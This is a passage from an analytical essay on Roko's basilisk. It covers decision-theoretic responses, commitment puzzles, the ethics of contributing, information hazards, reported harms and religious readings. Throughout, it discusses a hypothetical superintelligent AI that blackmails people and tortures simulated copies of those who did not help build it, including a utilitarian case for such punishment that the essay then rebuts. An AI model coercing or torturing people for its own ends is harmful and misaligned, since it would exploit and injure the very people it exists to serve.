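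A person might also carry out the plan she made. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice and described it as cooperation between a person's present and future selves. The later self could always obey the first, or the selves could compromise. As Jaffray points out, a resolute person can avoid plans that are certain to do worse than an alternative. But she has to let events that can no longer happen influence her choice. At the urn, she bets on black because of what she would have won if the ball had been yellow.

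Jaffray asks why later selves should cooperate if they now prefer something else. He suggests that cooperation may be easier among them than between strangers, because they share many interests and can't hide their intentions. He also considers a weaker commitment, under which each self only rules out choices that aren't part of any undominated plan. This protects the person from repeatedly paying to return to where she started, and from paying to avoid information. But she may still combine choices from several good plans into a bad one.

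Infra-Bayesianism, a theory developed by the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy, makes resoluteness part of updating. Kosoy and Alexander Appel published it in a series of posts in 2020. It is meant for agents in a world too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe completely. Like Gilboa and Schmeidler's agent, the agent applies maxmin to a convex set, but each member of the set also includes a number that records the expected utility from situations the news has ruled out. The agent also doesn't separately rescale each member's probabilities to add up to 1.

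Suppose again that n of the 60 unknown balls are black. After hearing "not yellow", an infra-Bayesian agent counts $100n/90 for a bet on black and still counts $100(60 − n)/90 for the yellow balls, so the total is $66.67 for every n. A bet on red totals $33.33 plus the same amount for yellow, which falls to $33.33 in the worst case, when n = 60. The agent therefore bets on black as planned, like an updateless agent that chose its policy before any news.

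The theory can also handle predictors. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, the agent considers one environment in which the predictor foresaw one box and another in which it foresaw both. If the agent's action contradicts the prediction, the theory assigns an infinite reward. A maxmin agent evaluates each policy by its worst case, which is always the environment where the prediction is correct. Taking one box is then worth $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000.

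An infra-Bayesian agent needs no pledge, because it already follows the policy that looked best at the outset. The sixth premise therefore matters mainly for people who can't stick to a plan without help. The agent's policy may be to contribute, refuse or toss a coin, depending on which hypotheses about punishers are in its set, and the theory doesn't determine those.

### The case for waiting

People also change their minds for good reasons. Suppose that someone who commits now gives up 1 unit, while someone who waits has a 90 per cent chance of learning that she needn't contribute and otherwise gives up the same amount later. The person who waits then gives up an expected 0.1 units, unless some agent punishes the delay itself.

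If d is the probability of punishment for delay and the penalty is 1,000,000, waiting is better only if d is below 0.9 in a million. A defender of the basilisk could easily claim that d is higher. But a punisher has little reason to penalize a delay that barely affects it, and another agent might punish people for committing before anyone knew whether superintelligence was safe. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that her best guesses are worthless, waiting is better under maxmin unless her best guess at the probability of punishment for delay exceeds her best guess for haste by more than 1 in a million.

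The 90 per cent figure is a guess. If the chance of useful news could be anything from zero to 90 per cent, waiting loses her 1 unit in the worst case, the same as committing. If delay isn't punished, waiting does no harm here as long as she can trust herself to use the news well, which a maxmin chooser can't always do.

Economists have studied the same trade-off in environmental policy, and two of them, Guillouet and Martimort, changed their answer. In *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (2019), they modeled someone who profits from a risky technology. An irreversible disaster becomes more likely once the technology's accumulated use passes a tipping point, but he doesn't know where that point is or whether he has passed it. He would like to commit to restraint, but later he will want to do more than he planned. Guillouet and Martimort concluded that a precautionary principle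 fixing his activity for a set period is never optimal, because it prevents him from adjusting to what he learns.

The next version of the work, *Precaution, Information and Time-Inconsistency* (Martimort and Guillouet, 2020), reached a different conclusion. It proved that a temporary cap is optimal if the decision-maker would otherwise start at a high level of activity and cut back as the effects accumulate, which happens when the tipping point is unlikely to come early. The cap still prevents him from responding to new information, but the gain in self-control outweighs that disadvantage.

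Guillouet and Martimort (2026), in *Institutional Design For Environmental Acts*, consider a series of officials who don't take into account that no disaster has happened so far. If the officials are too ready to believe that the tipping point has passed, they see less reason for restraint. An early cap on activity then helps, at least when the later of two possible tipping points is close or far away. If the officials are too optimistic, a minimum level of activity may be better.

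These results show that a rigid commitment can be worthwhile even though it sacrifices information. But they offer little support for committing to contribute, because the caps temporarily limit a dangerous activity. If building superintelligence resembles the technology in these models, the cap should apply to contributing.

A person could benefit more from later evidence by committing to a rule, such as contributing only if that evidence makes the punisher sufficiently more likely than its opposite. In their 2019 draft, Guillouet and Martimort found that plans that respond to current beliefs can restore commitment. They doubted that such plans were practical, because the person's present and future selves would have to compensate one another.

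### Can a pledge bind anyone?

Even if committing is worthwhile, a person may not be able to commit just by deciding to. The philosopher Gregory Kavka raised this problem in 1983 with his toxin puzzle. A billionaire offers someone a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, and she keeps it whether or not she drinks. By the afternoon, drinking would only make her ill. Kavka argued that a rational person knows she won't drink, and so can't intend to.

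The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed. He thought the rational act is the one that makes her life go best among those compatible with her sincere commitments. On his view, she can form the intention, and once she has, she should drink.

The puzzle arises only when someone foresees that she won't want to pay what she pledged, but a commitment is useful to her mainly in those cases. If a punisher judges people by what they contribute, and she still fears it when payment falls due, she has a reason to pay. In the prize example, however, she knows today that she will prefer to refuse next year. If Kavka is right, she can't sincerely intend to contribute, and signing a pledge doesn't help. If Gauthier is right, she can, and her resolution is enough without a signature.

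An outside penalty avoids the puzzle by changing what she will want to do. After the prize announcement she will prefer refusing by only 0.38 units, so she will contribute if backing out would lose her a deposit of 0.5 units. The Basilisk Center's pledge has no such penalty, so it gives signatories no protection against changing their minds, though it also leaves them free to act on anything they learn.

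## Ethical objections to acting on the argument

Even a commitment that serves a person's interests can be morally wrong. The basilisk model includes only her own losses, so it can't settle the moral question. Suppose the punisher has a 3 in a million chance of existing and there is no opposite punisher. With the usual payoffs, she loses 1 unit by contributing and avoids an expected loss of 3, for a net gain of 2. But her contribution may also make the punisher slightly more likely to exist, and it would punish other people too. If a million others refuse and each would lose 1,000,000 units, raising the punisher's probability by 2 in a trillion causes them a total expected loss of 2 units, which equals her net gain.

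### Giving in to coercion

People who pay ransoms make kidnapping more profitable, which puts others in danger. Contributing out of fear may likewise endanger others by rewarding the threat. In the earlier example, where 10 of 100 people contribute, the threat would no longer be worth making if even one of the ten refused. By contributing, each of them protects herself but helps cause the suffering of the other 90.

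A contributor can answer that the agent does the harm, not her. Few people would tell a family to let a kidnapper kill their child to discourage other kidnappers. She may also be powerless to end the threat, because an agent that loses little by punishing would keep it up whether or not she gave in. This is a good answer if the threat is credible. If the threat is far-fetched, she risks little by refusing, and it is harder to excuse her for endangering others to protect herself.

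Yudkowsky suggested in his 2010 comment, reproduced on the LessWrong wiki, that a well-designed AI could cancel out the effects of whatever people had done under genuine blackmail, so that no superintelligence would gain by blackmailing them. Frightened individuals would then no longer have to resist on everyone's behalf, but only once someone had built such an AI.

### Helping to build a torturer

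Unlike someone who pays a ransom to an existing kidnapper, a person who contributes to the basilisk helps create the agent behind the threat. The contributor is therefore complicit in whatever it does to the people who refused to contribute.

She might reply that superintelligence is coming anyway and that her help makes no difference. But if her help is worth nothing to the agent, it has no reason to threaten her for it. A defender could say that the agent gains from many contributions together, each negligible. Even so, each contribution may raise the punisher's probability by more than the break-even figure above. If a million contributors together raised it by 1 in 1,000, the average contributor would raise it by 1 in a billion, which is 500 times that figure.

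Someone who acts on the argument could also plead duress. People generally blame a person less for what she does under threat, and English law treats duress as a defense to many crimes, though not to murder. But the defense is for people who face an actual threat, and she has only read an argument that one might exist.

The Basilisk Center's signatories can also reply that they pledged to support only "safe and ethical" development. An AI that tortures people for past failures to help is hardly safe, so if their efforts succeed, there will be no punisher. This largely clears them of complicity. It also makes the threat very strange, because the punisher would spare people who had tried to prevent its existence. The reply makes sense only if a superintelligence could be both good and a punisher, as Roko supposed.

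### Punishing people for what they did not do

Roko himself granted that the punishment would be unjust. The people his AI treated worst would include many of those who had done most for its cause. It would punish a donor who knew about existential risks and gave 90 per cent of her spare income, but not someone who had never thought about the subject and gave nothing.

Knowledge affects blame. A passer-by who sees a child drowning and walks on is more to blame than one who doesn't notice. A defender could add that if only informed people are punished, everyone punished had fair warning. But fair warning of a rule includes what the rule requires, and the possible punishers make conflicting demands. The penalty is also far out of proportion, since few people think even the callous passer-by deserves torture.

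The philosopher Isabel Millar, quoted in IFLScience's *Roko's basilisk*, points out the moralism in the story. The AI's task is to protect humankind, so people who don't help create it supposedly wish others ill. But someone may refuse out of concern for others, because she thinks that rushing to build a superintelligence could kill everyone.

Simulation makes the punishment even harder to justify, because if an accurate copy of a dead person is a different person, the AI would be torturing somebody who had never refused anything.

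### Could a benevolent agent punish?

Roko thought that a utilitarian AI would accept the injustice because it would judge the policy by total welfare. About 150,000 people die each day, so a threat that brought a good superintelligence into existence one day sooner could save that many lives. A reader commenting on the LessWrong wiki makes a similar case with self-driving cars. Traffic accidents kill about 1.25 million people a year. If self-driving cars would halve that number and some people opposed them, the reader asks, why wouldn't a utilitarian AI kill 100,000 opponents a year to save a net 500,000 lives?

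Unlike the opponents in that example, the basilisk's victims are no longer in the way. The whole benefit of punishing them has to come from a threat that has already had its effect, and a utilitarian must weigh their suffering against that benefit. In the version from Tom Chivers's book that West Coast Stat Views quotes, the torture lasts for billions of subjective years. Suppose each person saved would live another 40 years, so that one day's head start is worth 6 million years of life. If a year of torture is only as bad as a year of life is good, torturing one copy for a billion years cancels the benefit of a 167-day head start. Torturing thirty victims for that long would cancel the benefit of almost 14 years. A milder punishment would be easier to justify, but it would also frighten fewer people.

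Benevolence also makes bluffing more attractive. An indifferent agent loses little by punishing someone, but a benevolent one counts the victim's loss as well. Suppose it values that loss at 1,000,000 units, and that a person has a 1 in 10 chance of contributing if the agent really would punish her for refusing. Even if bluffing never worked on anyone, punishing would be the better policy only if each contribution were worth more than 9 million units.

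Another reader asks about an AI that rewards the people who tried to create it and does nothing to anyone else. This would give people a reason to contribute without torturing anybody. A defender could reply that a benevolent superintelligence would already be giving everyone a very good life, so a bonus might motivate people less than a threat would. That may be true, but an agent that cared about people would need strong evidence of it before choosing torture.

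Yudkowsky answered that torture and blackmail are contrary to common human values, so an AI that used them would be neither friendly nor utilitarian. He is surely right about an AI designed to pursue what humanity would want on reflection, because very few people want anyone to torture donors. His claim about a utilitarian AI is weaker. Utilitarianism rules out torture only when the expected harm outweighs the expected benefit, and the calculations above depend on guesses about how well the threat works. Developers might also try to give an AI humanity's values but end up giving it a cruder goal of maximizing welfare, which is close to what Roko feared.

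### Does knowing about the basilisk create a duty?

The Basilisk Center calls the hypothesis so consequential that "mere awareness of it transforms one's moral obligations". Knowledge can create duties when it reveals a danger to other people. A landlord who discovers that a boiler is leaking carbon monoxide, for example, has to warn his tenants. Someone who hears about the basilisk, however, learns mainly of a possible danger to herself, which gives her a prudential reason to act but no obvious moral one.

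The Center could answer that she also learns about superintelligence, which might save or end a great many lives. Learning this could well create a duty to contribute. But suppose she became certain that no future agent would punish anyone. If she still had the duty, it would rest on the benefits and dangers of AI, and the basilisk would add nothing to it. Otherwise, what seemed like a duty was only fear of punishment.

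The two motives also lead to different conduct. Someone worried about real risks from AI will look for whatever reduces them, which might be safety research, regulation or slower development, and can change course as evidence about actual systems comes in. Someone afraid of punishment has to guess what the punisher wants, and may end up speeding up a project that she herself thinks is dangerous. Fear of punishment does sometimes get people to do what they ought to do anyway, such as paying taxes, but taxpayers can look up what they owe.

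### The ethics of spreading the argument

Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information may cause harm or help someone cause it. If the basilisk hypothesis is true, it is an extreme example, because people are safe until someone tells them about it. The Basilisk Center accepts the label but publishes the argument in full. Its *Community* page offers online study groups worldwide and monthly or bimonthly meetings in London, Berlin and New York.

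One could defend telling people about the hypothesis by arguing that more contributors would mean an earlier and safer superintelligence, which would benefit everybody. This is the same utilitarian reasoning that Roko's AI would use to justify punishment, and the people who are told would bear the risk. If the hypothesis is false, telling them doesn't expose them to punishment, but it may still frighten them.

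Yudkowsky took the strictest view. He thought posting Roko's argument was wrong, whether or not it was sound, for the same reason it is wrong for the villains in Langford's story to spray the deadly image on walls, hoping to destroy some innocent person's mind. He even thought experts should avoid explaining why a hazardous idea fails, in case somebody repairs it. That seems too strict for an idea that millions of people can look up, because those who have already heard the threat most need to hear the objections.

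### What evidence is there of harm?

The best-known report of distress is Roko's secondhand mention of nightmares suffered by one person, who wished to remain anonymous. Singler (2016), in *Don't Read This Post*, quotes Yudkowsky's notice about psychological damage to some readers, which he said would be reason enough to remove the post even if everything in it was false. That is a reasonable standard for a moderator, but he did not say in the notice how many readers were affected or describe the damage.

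Later accounts don't establish how many people the basilisk affected. Gwern, a writer and longtime LessWrong user, reported that only a few people there seemed to take it very seriously, and found it funny how many outsiders were sure they knew who was affected. In the Nation article *The Trans Cult Who Believes AI Will Either Save Us*, Byron (2025) describes the basilisk as traumatizing for "many Rationalists" but gives no evidence that there were many.

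A PubMed search finds no study of distress caused by the basilisk. The closest research is on fear of AI in general. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a review of the psychiatric literature, describes anxiety about humanity's future, which imagined scenarios, media coverage and warnings from prominent experts may strengthen. Such distress may be worse in people who tolerate uncertainty badly or tend to expect catastrophe. The basilisk would plausibly affect the same people most, since it is an imagined catastrophe that nobody can completely rule out. The number of people it has affected is unknown.

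Byron also connects the basilisk to the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalist community around LessWrong. The Independent's *A year after border agent's killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* links the group to six deaths since 2022, including those of two of its own members. When the article appeared in early 2026, seven people were in jail in three states and none of the criminal cases had gone to trial. According to Byron, the group's leader saw her followers as the people intent on solving the basilisk. Byron also hints that fear of the basilisk played some part in two suicides, but doesn't quote either person on the subject, or any defendant who gives it as a motive for a crime. The Independent's list of the group's apparent beliefs covers veganism, animal rights, gender identity and AI, but not the basilisk.

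Longreads' *The Delirious Violent Impossible True Story of the Zizians* (2025) quotes a Wired reporter who began to feel that the story was a kind of basilisk, because anyone who examined it became trapped in its world. The comparison isn't evidence about what the group believed. Judging by these reports, the basilisk was one of several ideas around the Zizians, and nobody has shown that it caused any of the violence.

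### Why suppression backfired

The ban on discussing the basilisk drew attention to it. A few months after the deletion, an anonymous wiki editor wrote that LessWrong's members "really do believe" they had to censor one evil idea to protect everyone's sanity. The editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments, and the ban kept LessWrong's members from correcting the claim on the site.

The LessWrong wiki compares the basilisk to shock sites and online horror stories, which people pass on partly because they are supposed to be harmful. It quotes Bostrom's advice that "in many cases, the best response is no response". Yudkowsky could have ignored the post and let it be forgotten, or removed it quietly with a note saying that the argument was wrong and had upset someone. The wiki rightly avoids generalizing from one unusual incident, since bans that work attract little notice.

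### Pledges and donations

Insurers and protection rackets both take money from people who fear a loss, but an insurer has evidence of the danger and pays out, and its customers can compare prices before they sign. Although the Basilisk Center has not threatened anyone, it describes a terrible danger without saying how likely it is, then asks readers for pledges and donations, even though nobody has any reason to think that a punisher would take the donations into account.

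One of the Basilisk Center's activities, "The Vigil", shows the connection between fear and commitment unusually clearly. The half-hour exercise consists of a reading, 15 minutes of silent reflection, and a personal commitment to some concrete action before the next session. The Center says that the Vigil "transforms anxiety into intention", and on the same page that engagement with the ideas "leads naturally" to the pledge.

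In the Center's favor, most people who signed the pledge would lose nothing, and the Center describes the Vigil as focused awareness, not fear. The risk is mainly to anxious readers, who may take the offer of a timestamped record of good faith as a sign that they need one. Signing a pledge to escape torture is also an odd way to show good faith. The Conversation raises the old question of whether belief adopted for expediency, as in Pascal's wager, counts as belief at all, and the same doubt applies to the pledge.

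Charities that work on AI safety also raise money by describing frightening possibilities, but they ask donors to help reduce a danger to everyone that exists whether or not a particular donor has heard of it. If the basilisk hypothesis were true, a fundraiser who used it would put donors in personal danger by mentioning it, and then ask them for money to relieve that danger.

### The basilisk as religion

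Beth Singler has studied the basilisk as "implicit religion", meaning beliefs and practices that work like a religion for people who don't think of them as one. Her *Roko's Basilisk or Pascal's?* examines the thought experiment's debt to older religious arguments, the uproar and anxiety over it on the LessWrong forum, and the expectation that the Singularity, the arrival of superintelligent AI, will be a being with its own agency. The Last Word on Nothing's *Who's Afraid of Roko's Basilisk?* notes the irony that the people likely to come up with such an argument have no patience with religion. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) also classes the basilisk among LessWrong's "implicitly religious thought experiments".

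Other writers find the religion more explicit. Millar refers to the basilisk's "vengeful Abrahamic nature" and its Old Testament style: "he's nice, but only if you deserve it". The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* treats Roko's idea as a "literal" example of formal religious belief in technology, alongside Way of the Future, a church devoted to AI. That label is hard to accept for Roko's blog post, because he wanted to prevent the punishing god from being built and most of his readers rejected the argument. It fits the Basilisk Center better. The Center says the Vigil is "not a religious" practice, but its weekly passage, silent contemplation and resolution resemble parts of many church services.

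Scholars of religion have placed such ideas within wider apocalyptic thinking about AI. Geraci and Robinson's *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* presents a set of papers, including one by Singler on hope and despair in visions of an AI apocalypse.

The argument's resemblance to religion helps to explain why the basilisk appeals to people who have never heard of timeless decision theory. The resemblance doesn't show that the argument is unsound, but it does raise an objection that believers have long had to answer. A being that tortures people for failing to serve it may be worth fearing, but its power gives it no moral authority, so someone who obeys it is giving in to a tyrant, even if obeying is wise.

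### The basilisk and the AI industry in 2026

Critics of the AI industry have lately used the basilisk against it. The programmer Carl Brown, whom West Coast Stat Views quoted in July 2026, presents the basilisk as one of the extraordinary powers that believers ascribe to a future super-AI, and calls the belief "unhinged". The LessWrong wiki had warned about this kind of damage under the heading "weirdness points", the idea that people who advocate too many strange things at once make it harder for others to take any of them seriously. Readers who meet the basilisk alongside evidence about the risks of AI may dismiss both, even though the evidence doesn't depend on the basilisk.

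Albert Burneko makes a more serious moral argument in Defector's *What If We Could Have A Future?* (2026). He was responding to warnings that AI might kill everyone, written by two Anthropic engineers, one of whom, Jacob Coxon, had quit. Burneko finds the fear laughable, but his main complaint is that most people in the industry who express it keep building AI, and want the public to stop asking whether to build it and ask only how. He sees the same trick in the basilisk, which leads people to react to one imagined future as if it were fixed and to give up the idea of deciding together what to allow.

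Burneko can't know the motives of everyone who works in AI, and a person could think the technology is dangerous and still believe she makes it safer by staying. His point about the basilisk holds without any claims about motives. As one reader of the LessWrong wiki observed, the basilisk cannot exist unless humans cooperate to create it. One person can't prevent that by refusing, so the argument is always addressed to an individual, who is supposed to take everyone else's conduct as given. Governments, acting alone or through an international agreement, wouldn't have to take that conduct as given. If they could stop people from building a superintelligence likely to punish anyone, they would protect both contributors and refusers, and nobody would need to guess what the punisher wanted.
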